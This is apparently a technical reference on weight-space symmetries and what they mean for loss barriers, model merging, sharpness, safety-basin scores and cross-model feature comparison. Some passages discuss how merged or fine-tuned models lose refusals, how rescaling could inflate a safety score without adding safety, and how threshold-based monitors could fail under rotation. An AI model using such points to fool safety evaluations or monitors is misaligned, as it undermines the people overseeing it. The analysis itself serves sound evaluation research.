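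The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs with a small added box whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while those trained without it ignored it. According to the second proposition, a continuous path of low loss joins even dissimilar models if the network is large enough, and in the experiments quadratic curves were enough to form such paths. Somewhere along any such path, the model must change which cue it uses.

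Straight lines between the two kinds of network had loss barriers, even after activation matching. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no symmetry makes two models linearly connected, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites the general claim as proved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, correctly calls it a conjecture.

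The conjecture is false as literally stated. The two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand agree on every input in their task, so they are mechanistically similar, but no reordering of their neurons connects them by a straight line of low loss. Rescaling the neurons doesn't help, because for any positive factors, the first layer at some point on the line depends on at most one combination of the two inputs, which is too little to solve the task. The conjecture can still be true of solutions that training finds, which are Lubana and colleagues' main concern.

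The measured barrier also depends on which symmetries are used to match the networks. Earlier researchers used only permutations and argued that other symmetries were unlikely to matter for trained networks. Theus and colleagues later showed that, in transformers, rotations can remove a barrier that remains after permutation. A barrier between two separately trained transformers is therefore weak evidence about their mechanisms if the search covered only permutations.

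In one test, Lubana and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned on images without the box still used the box as a shortcut, even though it performed well on clean images. The original training data had the box in 60% of images, and they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without it, using a small learning rate. The network then reached 75.8% accuracy on images without a box, but only 17.5% when the box was in a random position. When they replaced the photograph and kept the box, the network still gave the class that the box indicated 90.1% of the time.

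They then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss, one that created a barrier between the old and new weights and one that made the network's internal representations similar with and without the box. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the network followed the box on only 8.75% of replaced images. Both terms were needed, so the result does not show that a barrier alone is enough to remove a shortcut.

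### What a flat line leaves open

Connected models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that connected ResNets gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of images, compared with 10.5% for networks trained from different random weights. Part of this gap is expected because the connected group included models interpolated between trained networks, which share weights by construction.

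In the same experiments, mixtures of one type of network were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints, although the test loss had no barrier. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An overfitted network is confident even when it is wrong, and confident errors add a lot to the loss. A mixture can be wrong more often but less confident, so its loss need not rise. In a related experiment, the loss had a barrier on the training data but only a plateau on the test data.

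*Flat oceans* (2026) therefore measures outputs separately from loss, using the average distance from a mixture's outputs to those of the two endpoints. This average is never less than half the distance between the endpoints' outputs. If two models disagree substantially on some inputs, every mixture must differ substantially from at least one of them on those inputs, however low its loss.

### Why average loss cannot bound rare behaviour

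Suppose harmful requests make up a fraction p of the test data. The average loss is then

L = (1 − p) × L_ordinary + p × L_harmful.

If the loss on ordinary requests changes at a steady rate along the line, a barrier of ε in the average allows the loss on harmful requests to rise by up to ε/p above its own straight line. With p = 1/10,000 and ε = 0.01, the rise can reach 100, enough to turn near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. If the ordinary loss falls below its own line, it could offset an even larger rise. If the data contain no harmful requests, the barrier does not limit how the model responds to them.

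Measuring the loss only on harmful requests helps, but it can still miss a large change in behaviour. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long and only its first token is uncertain. If that token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the model begins a refusal 10% of the time instead of 90%, but the average loss per token rises by only ln(9)/50, or about 0.04.

Experiments on language models show that safety and capability can change differently as the weights change. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) tested models along a straight line in weight space from a model with weaker safety tuning to one with stronger safety tuning. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell gradually along the line, while accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the weights of four open models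 in random directions. Capability declined gradually, but safety stayed level at first and then dropped abruptly.

### A barrier for behaviour

The natural remedy is to put the behaviour of interest into the barrier formula. *BUMP* notes that one can define an accuracy barrier in the same way as a loss barrier. For safety, let H(θ) be the share of a fixed set of harmful requests to which a model with weights θ gives a harmful response. The behaviour barrier is

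the maximum, over λ from 0 to 1, of H((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)H(A) + λH(B)].

Suppose a base model responds harmfully to 60% of the requests, its safety-tuned version to 2%, and a model with their averaged weights to 45%. If the rate changed linearly between the two original models, it would be 31% at the midpoint, so the barrier is at least 14 percentage points. As with the loss barrier, a value of zero would not make the merged model safe, since 31% is still far above 2%. Anyone who plans to release a merged model needs to know its harmful-response rate as well as the barrier.

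The result also depends on how H is measured. Peng and colleagues tested points on the line from LLaMA2-7B to its chat version with 80 harmful requests, counting refusals by searching for keywords. When they used the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, which the keyword search counted as a refusal. With only 80 independent requests, a model with a true harmful-response rate of 3% would give no harmful response about 9% of the time. And because the barrier is the maximum of several noisy measurements, it tends to come out above zero even if the true rate changes steadily, so the worst point should be retested on new requests.

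### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this directly in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They merged the base version of each of two models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, with its instruction-tuned version at nine values of λ. They tested each merge on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The table compares some of the ToxiGen scores, for which higher is safer, with the values that a steady change would give.

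| λ | Gemma, measured | Gemma, steady change | Qwen, measured | Qwen, steady change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 58.1 | 80.6 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Both families have their largest shortfall at λ = 0.9, about 24 points for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. A developer who checked only capability would have missed it. At λ = 0.9, Gemma scored 76.2% on a test of following explicit instructions and 55.1% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 77.1% and 55.8% for the fully instruction-tuned model.

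One concern is that the capability figures come from merges along an arc (spherical interpolation), and Hu and colleagues do not state which method they used for the safety tests. The arc and the straight line almost coincide, though, when the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. A bigger concern is that the ToxiGen score may not measure toxic generation. Hu and colleagues describe it that way, but they ran their evaluations with a standard toolkit whose ToxiGen task asks the model whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score is almost exactly 43.2 from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. If they used the standard task, the sweep shows a barrier in recognising hate speech, not in harmful responses.

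The sudden jump between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 also needs an explanation. Peng and colleagues found that models near LLaMA2's chat version, on the line leading to it, were about as safe as the chat version itself. The Gemma and Qwen results could reflect a different behaviour or a real abrupt change, but they could also come from prompting the merged and original models differently. Testing more points between 0.9 and 1 with identical prompts would help settle this.

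### Does the base model set a floor on safety?

Averaging models' weights does not guarantee that the merged model's behaviour lies between theirs. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but their own scores do not support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. On WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored above their base models, by up to 2.6 points. These differences are small and may partly be noise.

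The argument also leaves out how useful the model is to someone who wants to misuse it. The Gemma base model scored 19.4% on following instructions, compared with 76.2% for the merge at λ = 0.9. If a merge has lost most of its refusals but still follows instructions well, it could be much more useful to such a person than the base model, even if both respond harmfully at the same rate.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Both original models are public, so anyone can already make the merge or fine-tune the refusals away, and publishing the merge may add little to what a determined attacker can do. But ordinary users may expect the merge to be as safe as the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues call for rigorous safety testing of any merged model before use.

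### Which conclusions need matching first

Researchers should match two models before inferring from a barrier that they work differently. For separately trained transformers, the search should include rotations as well as permutations. A shared ancestor makes a large reordering less likely, as Juneja and colleagues found, but checking takes little compute. If a barrier remains, researchers should then test the models on inputs where the suspected strategies give different answers, as HANS does for word overlap. These tests don't require matching because they compare only outputs.

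The absence of a loss barrier between two models after matching does not show that they work alike. Models A and B in the refusal example have no barrier between them even before matching, but they differ, though only on harmless requests that contain alarming words and dangerous requests that don't.

A developer can test a merged model's behaviour directly, without first matching the neurons of the two endpoints. But the behaviour barrier is specific to the two sets of weights being merged. Reordering the neurons of one endpoint before merging does not change how that endpoint behaves, but it may change how the merged model behaves, so the new merged model needs its own safety test.

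## Measurements that change while the model stays the same

Researchers often summarise a checkpoint with a single number, such as the size of its weights or how fast its loss rises when the weights change. If a symmetry changes that number, the number describes the particular weights and not the function they compute. The best-known example is the flatness of a minimum.

### How rescaling makes a flat minimum look sharp

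A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Researchers have long hypothesized that networks at flat minima do better on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that rescaling a ReLU network changes most measures of flatness but none of the network's outputs.

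The earlier ReLU neuron has slope wv, which is 1 at both (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to both weights changes the first copy's slope to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second's to 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02. If the correct slope is 1 and the loss is (wv − 1)², the loss rises from 0 to about 0.04 in the first copy and about 1.04 in the second.

Many measures of sharpness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For this neuron, the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is 2(w² + v²), which is 4 for the first copy and about 200 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp by this measure. In deeper networks, rescaling can make the loss steep in many directions at once.

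Two other definitions of flatness also fail. One uses the volume of the connected region where the loss stays within ε of the minimum. For this neuron, that region lies between two hyperbolas and has infinite area, so every minimum counts as equally flat. The other uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At (0.1, 10), a step of 0.1 brings w to 0 and switches the neuron off. Dinh and colleagues could not construct the same failure for a version of this measure that searches only a random subspace.

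"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" (Dinh et al., 2017) acknowledges that, among minima found by ordinary training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. It argues that flatness alone cannot explain this, because a sharp copy of the same network generalises equally well.

Sharpness can still matter for further training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled layers of trained networks and confirmed that this left the function unchanged. But when training resumed, the large gradients created by the rescaling could push SGD to a different function.

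### What common measures survive

Suppose S is a permutation or rotation and someone applies it to two checkpoints, A and B. Since S preserves lengths,

‖SA − SB‖ = ‖S(A − B)‖ = ‖A − B‖.

Rescaling does not preserve distance. Suppose network A has weights (w, v) = (1, 1), and two fine-tuned versions of it have weights (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Both versions have slope 1.1 and lie 0.1 from A. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 in all three networks changes A to (10, 0.1) and the other two to (11, 0.1) and (10, 0.11). Their distances from A are now 1 and 0.01, although each network computes the same function as before.

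The same rescaling can also change the angle between updates. The updates (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. After rescaling, they become (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), whose cosine similarity is 0.9998.

The table assumes that every checkpoint in a comparison undergoes the same symmetry transformation and the normalisation gains have been moved into the neighbouring matrices before any rotation. Transforming only one of two checkpoints generally changes the distance between them under all three symmetries.

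| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotating the residual stream | Rescaling neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Same | Same | Changes |
| Distance between checkpoints | Same | Same | Changes |
| Cosine similarity of two updates | Same | Same | Changes |
| Sharpness (trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) | Same | Same | Changes |
| Importance of one weight (size of its gradient) | Moves with the neuron | Changes | Changes |
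| Importance of a neuron (weight × gradient, summed over incoming weights) | Moves with the neuron | Same | Same |
| Effective dimension from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance | Same | Same | Changes for the rescaled layer |
| Effective dimension from parallel analysis | Same, apart from chance | Changes | Same if each coordinate is standardised |

The two importance scores differ because rescaling changes a weight and its gradient by inverse factors. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the slope, the gradient for w is vδ, which is δ at (w, v) = (1, 1) and 0.1δ at (10, 0.1). Multiplying this gradient by w gives δ in both cases.

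A list of a model's "safety-critical weights" can therefore depend on the coordinates. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence. Its method rewrites the weight matrices in coordinates based on activation statistics, which should concentrate safety-related information in fewer numbers. It then scores each number by the size of its gradient on safety data to decide what fine-tuning should preserve.

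### A count of dimensions that depends on the coordinates

The effective dimension of a set of activations is the number of directions in which they vary substantially. Parallel analysis estimates it by first shuffling each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then counts the components of the original data whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

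Suppose the activations vary along a single direction, with variance 2. If this direction is the first coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 2, so the real component's variance is no larger than the shuffled data's and the count is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the two coordinates has variance 1. Shuffling removes their correlation, so with enough tokens the largest variance in the shuffled data is only slightly above 1. The real component still has variance 2, so the count is 1.

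Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, measured the effect in five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper tests a method that uses parallel analysis to decide whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method finds the main directions in the document's activations, scores how much of the answer's activations lies along them, and compares the score with a fixed threshold. Karasan applied five rotations to each model and used three sets of questions, for 75 comparisons. On sample prompts, the rotated models produced the same text as the originals.

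In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of components for 79% of documents and the final decision for 26%. Rerunning the analysis on unrotated models with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions. The counts usually changed by only a few components out of about 39, but that moved many scores across the threshold.

In a simpler version of the analysis that only centred the data, rotation left the eigenvalues of the real data unchanged, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed because the shuffled reference was different. The full method also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of coordinates but not the effect of rotation.

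Karasan also tested two scores based on inner products between token vectors, which rotation cannot change. The scores changed by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error, and separated documents with evidence from those without about as well as the original score did. The study did not test safety monitors, but a monitor that applies a threshold to a coordinate-dependent score could fail in the same way.

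### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues call the region around a safety-tuned model in which random changes to the weights leave its refusals intact a "safety basin". For each layer i, they draw a random direction d_i and scale it to the length of the layer's own weights θ_i:

scaled direction = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) × ‖θ_i‖.

This normalisation makes a step of α = 0.1 move every layer by 10% of its norm, which is meant to make models with different weight scales comparable. The VISAGE score averages 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, over steps from −0.5 to 0.5 along three random directions. A higher score means a wider or deeper basin.

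A higher score should mean that safety survives fine-tuning better. This was tested on two chat models, LLaMA2-7B-chat, which scored 85.3, and Vicuna-7B, which scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. With 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. LLaMA2 complied less often both times, as predicted, but this is weak evidence because it comes from two models that both lost most of their protection.

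The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Removing it lowered Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score from 74.1 to 20.8, with no change to the weights.

### A bound based on the width of the basin

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, define a basin differently. They add independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight, without normalising by layer. A model has a σ-basin if its noisy copies perform, on average, nearly as well as the original.

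This leads to a bound on the damage from fine-tuning. Let p be the average safety score of the noisy copies before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The noisy copies of the fine-tuned model then have an average score of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The reason is that if D is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the two models come from nearly the same distribution, so no score can differ much between them on average.

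For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.003, the bound is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%. They give the radius of the guaranteed region as about 0.01, but with these values the bound at that distance is only 2%.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights further. The shortest measured distance was 0.071, for training on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Training on ordinary instructions moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and the official long-context version of the model is 152 away. The bound is practically zero in all these cases. It also covers only the noisy copies, so it would give no direct guarantee for a fine-tuned model released without noise.

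Random noise at σ = 0.003 moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the size of the basin. They argue that harmless fine-tuning within the basin should preserve safety. But distance alone is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning is harmless, since the shortest move they list came from training on harmful requests. They also searched for the worst direction and found that even a small step along it destroyed the model's abilities. A random direction is very unlikely to point that way in such a large space.

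### Which safety claims depend on the chosen weights

Neither group works out how symmetries affect its measure, so the following derivation is this reference's own.

Permutations and rotations preserve the lengths of weight vectors, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution after either change. VISAGE, σ, D and the bound therefore stay the same, apart from sampling error. But moving the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices, which has to happen before a rotation, multiplies different columns by different numbers. This leaves the outputs unchanged but can change all four measurements.

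Rescaling also affects Chen and colleagues' measurements. For the single neuron, small noise of size σ changes the slope by about σ√(w² + v²), which is 1.4σ at (1, 1) and 10σ at (10, 0.1). The copy at (10, 0.1) therefore tolerates about a seventh as much noise. Rescaling can also increase or decrease the distance D, as in the earlier three-checkpoint example. The theorem holds for every copy, but its guarantee differs from copy to copy.

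Normalising by layer, as Peng and colleagues do, corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not for rescaling a single neuron. If every weight in a layer grows tenfold, so does the random step, and the relative change is the same. But consider a layer of two neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 1. At α = 0.1, each weight typically changes by about 10%. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 makes the incoming weights (10, 1) and the outgoing weights (0.1, 1). The incoming weights now have a norm of about 10, so each typically changes by 0.71, which is 71% of the second neuron's incoming weight. The outgoing weights each typically change by 0.071, which is 71% of the first neuron's outgoing weight, so the same α now disrupts both neurons far more.

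Peng and colleagues tested models with gated feed-forward layers, which allow this kind of rescaling, so someone could change the models' VISAGE scores without changing any output.

The behaviour along a line between two checkpoints is safer to interpret. For a linear symmetry g,

g((1 − λ)A + λB) = (1 − λ)gA + λgB.

Each point on the transformed line therefore computes the same function as the corresponding point on the original line. Loss barriers, behaviour barriers, and Peng and colleagues' safety curve from LLaMA2-7B to its chat version do not change if both endpoints undergo the same transformation.

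In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a later claim about the shape of the basin on angles. They define an alignment direction as the weights of a safety-tuned model minus those of its untuned counterpart. In Llama-2-7B, updates from harmful fine-tuning were almost perpendicular to this direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that safety is fragile in perpendicular directions and penalise movement in those directions. In one set of experiments, the penalty reduced the average rate of harmful outputs after fine-tuning from 21.5% to 4.1%.

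The method clearly helps with the weights as released, but rescaling would change which updates count as perpendicular. Updates would also be nearly perpendicular by chance, since two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.00001. Yang and colleagues report a much larger figure for random directions, which suggests that they compared smaller groups of weights.

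| Claim | After reordering or rotation | After rescaling neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Some region around the model is safe | Holds | Holds, but its width changes |
| One model has a higher VISAGE score than another | Holds | Can reverse |
| The model tolerates noise of σ = 0.003 | Holds | Can fail |
| Harmful updates are perpendicular to the alignment direction | Holds | Can fail |
| Safety changes in a certain way along the line between two checkpoints | Holds | Holds |

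### Do trained models have arbitrary scales?

One reply is that ordinary training does not produce arbitrary rescalings. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along the directions of a continuous symmetry. For the neuron, the gradient is δ(v, w) and rescaling moves the weights along (w, −v), so the dot product of these two vectors is δ(vw − wv) = 0. Weight decay also favours balanced copies such as (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). Adam does not follow the gradient exactly, so the weights can drift along symmetry directions, but models trained with the same recipe probably end up with similar scales.

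The reply is strongest for models with a shared ancestor. LLaMA2-7B-chat and the Vicuna model in Peng and colleagues' test both descend from LLaMA2-7B, so their neurons should have similar scales. The same applies to the models in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses VISAGE to compare four ways of fine-tuning one Qwen model. The reply is weaker for Peng and colleagues' ranking of LLaMA3 against Mistral, since those models come from separate training runs.

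There is also some evidence that tolerance to noise is useful in practice. Chen and colleagues pretrained two small GPT-2 models, one normally and one with noise added to its weights. After instruction fine-tuning, the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining had risen by 0.55 for the normal model and 0.40 for the model trained with noise.

But people can also change the weights after training, and some compression methods already rotate them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting a model's weights without changing its function can increase the curvature of its loss and slow later fine-tuning, although an informed attacker can undo the change. If a safety basin score decided whether a model could be released, a developer could search for a rescaling that improves the score without making the model safer.

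### Measures built to be invariant

One remedy is to take the lowest value over all rescaled copies. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does this with the trace of the Hessian. For the neuron with slope 1, the lowest possible value of 2(w² + v²) is 4, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both score 4.

Another option is to choose a quantity in which the scale factors cancel. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) gives a general recipe for this, and one of its examples is the determinant of the Hessian, which doesn't change when the weights are rescaled by factors whose product is 1. However, the determinant can't distinguish between minima of a ReLU network with an active neuron. It is 0 at all of them, because the loss is constant along the direction that rescales the neuron.

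Sharpness can also be measured relative to changes in the model's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes one such measure, by Jang and colleagues (2022). It is based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each small change in the weights. Rescaling the weights also changes this matrix, and that change cancels the effect of the rescaling on measured sharpness.

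In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) treats all equivalent copies of a model as a single point and measures flatness in the resulting space. Under certain conditions, this flatness limits how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the input. Miyagawa also proves that if SGD in this space is stable at a solution that fits the training data exactly, the trace of the Hessian there is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the learning rate. Ordinary SGD treats rescaled copies differently, so the result does not directly apply to it. The flatness value also depends on the measure of distance chosen for the space.

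Some measures for comparing models are also invariant. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) rescaled attention matrices and reordered feed-forward neurons in three language models with about 7 billion parameters. The paper's similarity score between each model and its altered copy stayed at 1, while a competing measure fell substantially.

Researchers could make a safety basin score invariant to rescaling by first putting every model into a standard form. For a ReLU neuron, this means rescaling its incoming and outgoing weights to have the same length, which turns (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1). Gated layers and attention heads need similar steps. The random changes would then start from the same weights for every rescaled copy of a model, apart from reorderings, sign changes and rotations, which do not affect the average score.

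## Comparing neurons, features and steering directions across models

Interpretability researchers describe a model through its internal parts, such as neurons, features and directions that change its behaviour. To say that two models share a refusal feature, for example, they first have to know which changes of coordinates the architecture allows in that part of the network.

### Which parts keep their meaning

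Symmetries can reorder feed-forward neurons and sometimes rescale them, but cannot mix them, so a neuron that fires on years has an identifiable counterpart in every equivalent copy of a model. Coordinate 5 of the residual stream can represent something different in each copy, because equivalent copies can differ by a rotation of the whole stream. A rotation preserves only relations between vectors, such as angles and dot products.

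Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and model A represents politeness along (1, 0) and past tense along (0, 1). Model B is model A with its residual stream rotated by 90 degrees, so its politeness direction is (0, 1) and its past-tense direction is (−1, 0). Adding A's politeness vector to B's activations pushes B away from the past tense without making it more polite.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. For an activation h, a typical one computes

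f = ReLU(Eh + e) and then ĥ = Df + b,

where f lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each row of the encoder E detects a feature, and each column of the decoder D, the dictionary, gives that feature's direction. If an equivalent copy of the model has activations Sh, the autoencoder needs ESᵀ in place of E, SD in place of D and Sb in place of b. The features f are then the same as before. Separately trained models are not exact copies of each other, so whether a rotation also relates their features is a question for experiment.

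### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found, for each neuron in one model, the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

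excess correlation = the mean, over the other models, of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160m, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time but occasionally respond strongly, and they usually have a clear interpretation. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text.

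Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. But the share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

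Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off the others had little effect. Nandan and colleagues describe the second test as removing all the non-universal neurons. Taken literally, this means that deleting about 95% of the feed-forward neurons hardly affected the model. That is difficult to believe, so the comparison needs replication.

Two models may compute the same things even if only a small share of their neurons are universal. A combination of neurons in model B may compute what a single neuron computes in model A, and one-to-one matching would miss this correspondence.

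Individual neurons can matter to a network even if no other network has them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained the later layers. They repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, which did about as much damage as replacing the trained layers with random ones.

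They also matched neurons between separately trained ResNet20s. As the networks grew to 32 times their normal width, the correlation between matched neurons stayed nearly constant, even though the loss barrier between the networks shrank. Giving two networks the same frozen early layers helped much more than widening them. In two other image architectures, sharing just two blocks made neurons in the later layers agree much better. What two models share at the start therefore strongly affects whether their parts correspond.

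### One rotation between two training runs

A rotation could relate the residual streams of separately trained models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. The model has 71 million parameters and a residual stream of width 512. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on the models and compared their dictionaries by cosine similarity, the standard measure. At the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

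But an autoencoder trained on one seed's activations failed on another's. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean activation. Its average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven places tested, and was negative from layer 2 onward. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each place, using a single batch of activations and the Procrustes method described earlier. After rotation, the same autoencoder explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

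This is good evidence that a rotation lines up the main directions in which the activations vary, but weaker evidence that the features match. McCann ran the same tests on a toy transformer of about 104,000 parameters that checks bracket sequences. The autoencoders explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a high score doesn't require the same features.

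A more direct test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5.

The agreement between the dictionaries is puzzling because a large rotation between two models' activations should rotate their dictionaries too. Each dictionary has 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions. If one were randomly rotated against the other, the best match for a column would have a cosine similarity of only about √(2 ln 4096 / 512), or 0.18, but McCann found about 0.9. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and their columns may have moved little in training, but McCann doesn't state the starting weights. If this is the cause, the high similarity is weak evidence about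 what the models learned.

### Steering vectors without the rotation

McCann also tested steering vectors. Each is a model's average activation on sentences of one kind, such as positive ones, minus its average activation on sentences of the opposite kind. Adding the vector to the model's activations should push its outputs towards the first kind.

The toy models in this test shared frozen input and output weights, so some directions were the same in all of them. A vector that changes a model's count of open brackets worked almost equally well in models trained from other seeds. A second vector needed about four times the dose in those models. A third, at a dose that had no effect in its own model, lowered accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

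McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in the Pythia models, which share no weights, and used KL divergence to measure how far each vector moved a model's predicted probabilities. The vectors moved the predictions of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as far as those of the model they came from, so an unrotated vector disturbs another model more than its own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it does not show whether a positive-sentiment vector made the other models more negative. McCann sensibly recommends rotating the vector first, but reports steering results only for unrotated vectors.

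### Are the rotations random?

McCann makes a stronger claim as well, that the fitted rotations look like uniform draws from all possible rotations. The first piece of evidence is the distance between the rotation R and the identity I. For any orthogonal matrix of size d,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a uniformly random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance is close to √(2d), which is 32 for d = 512. McCann measured 31.99.

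However, every orthogonal matrix with a trace of zero has this distance. For example, a reordering that moves every coordinate gives exactly 32. The measurement does rule out many directions staying fixed, since ten fixed directions would lower the distance to about 31.7.

McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random rotations and could not tell them apart. A reordering that moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle could also pass this test, because its eigenvalues are evenly spread. However, R was 29.6 from the nearest permutation matrix, about as far as a random rotation would be, which is evidence against a reordering.

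The fitting method may make R look more random. Where the activations vary little, they barely constrain the fit, so noise largely determines that part of R.

Uniform rotations would not be surprising, though, because the usual random starting weights favour no rotation over another and gradient descent preserves that symmetry. Adam's steps depend on the coordinates, so it could cause a departure from uniformity that these tests are too coarse to detect. The evidence also comes from a single author and very small models, and McCann names models above 10 billion parameters as the main open test.

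### Preferred axes

Other research has found that training gives the residual stream preferred axes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites work by Elhage and colleagues (2023) and van Nierop (2024), in which a few coordinates of trained transformers had statistics unlike the rest. If all directions were equivalent, every coordinate should have similar statistics.

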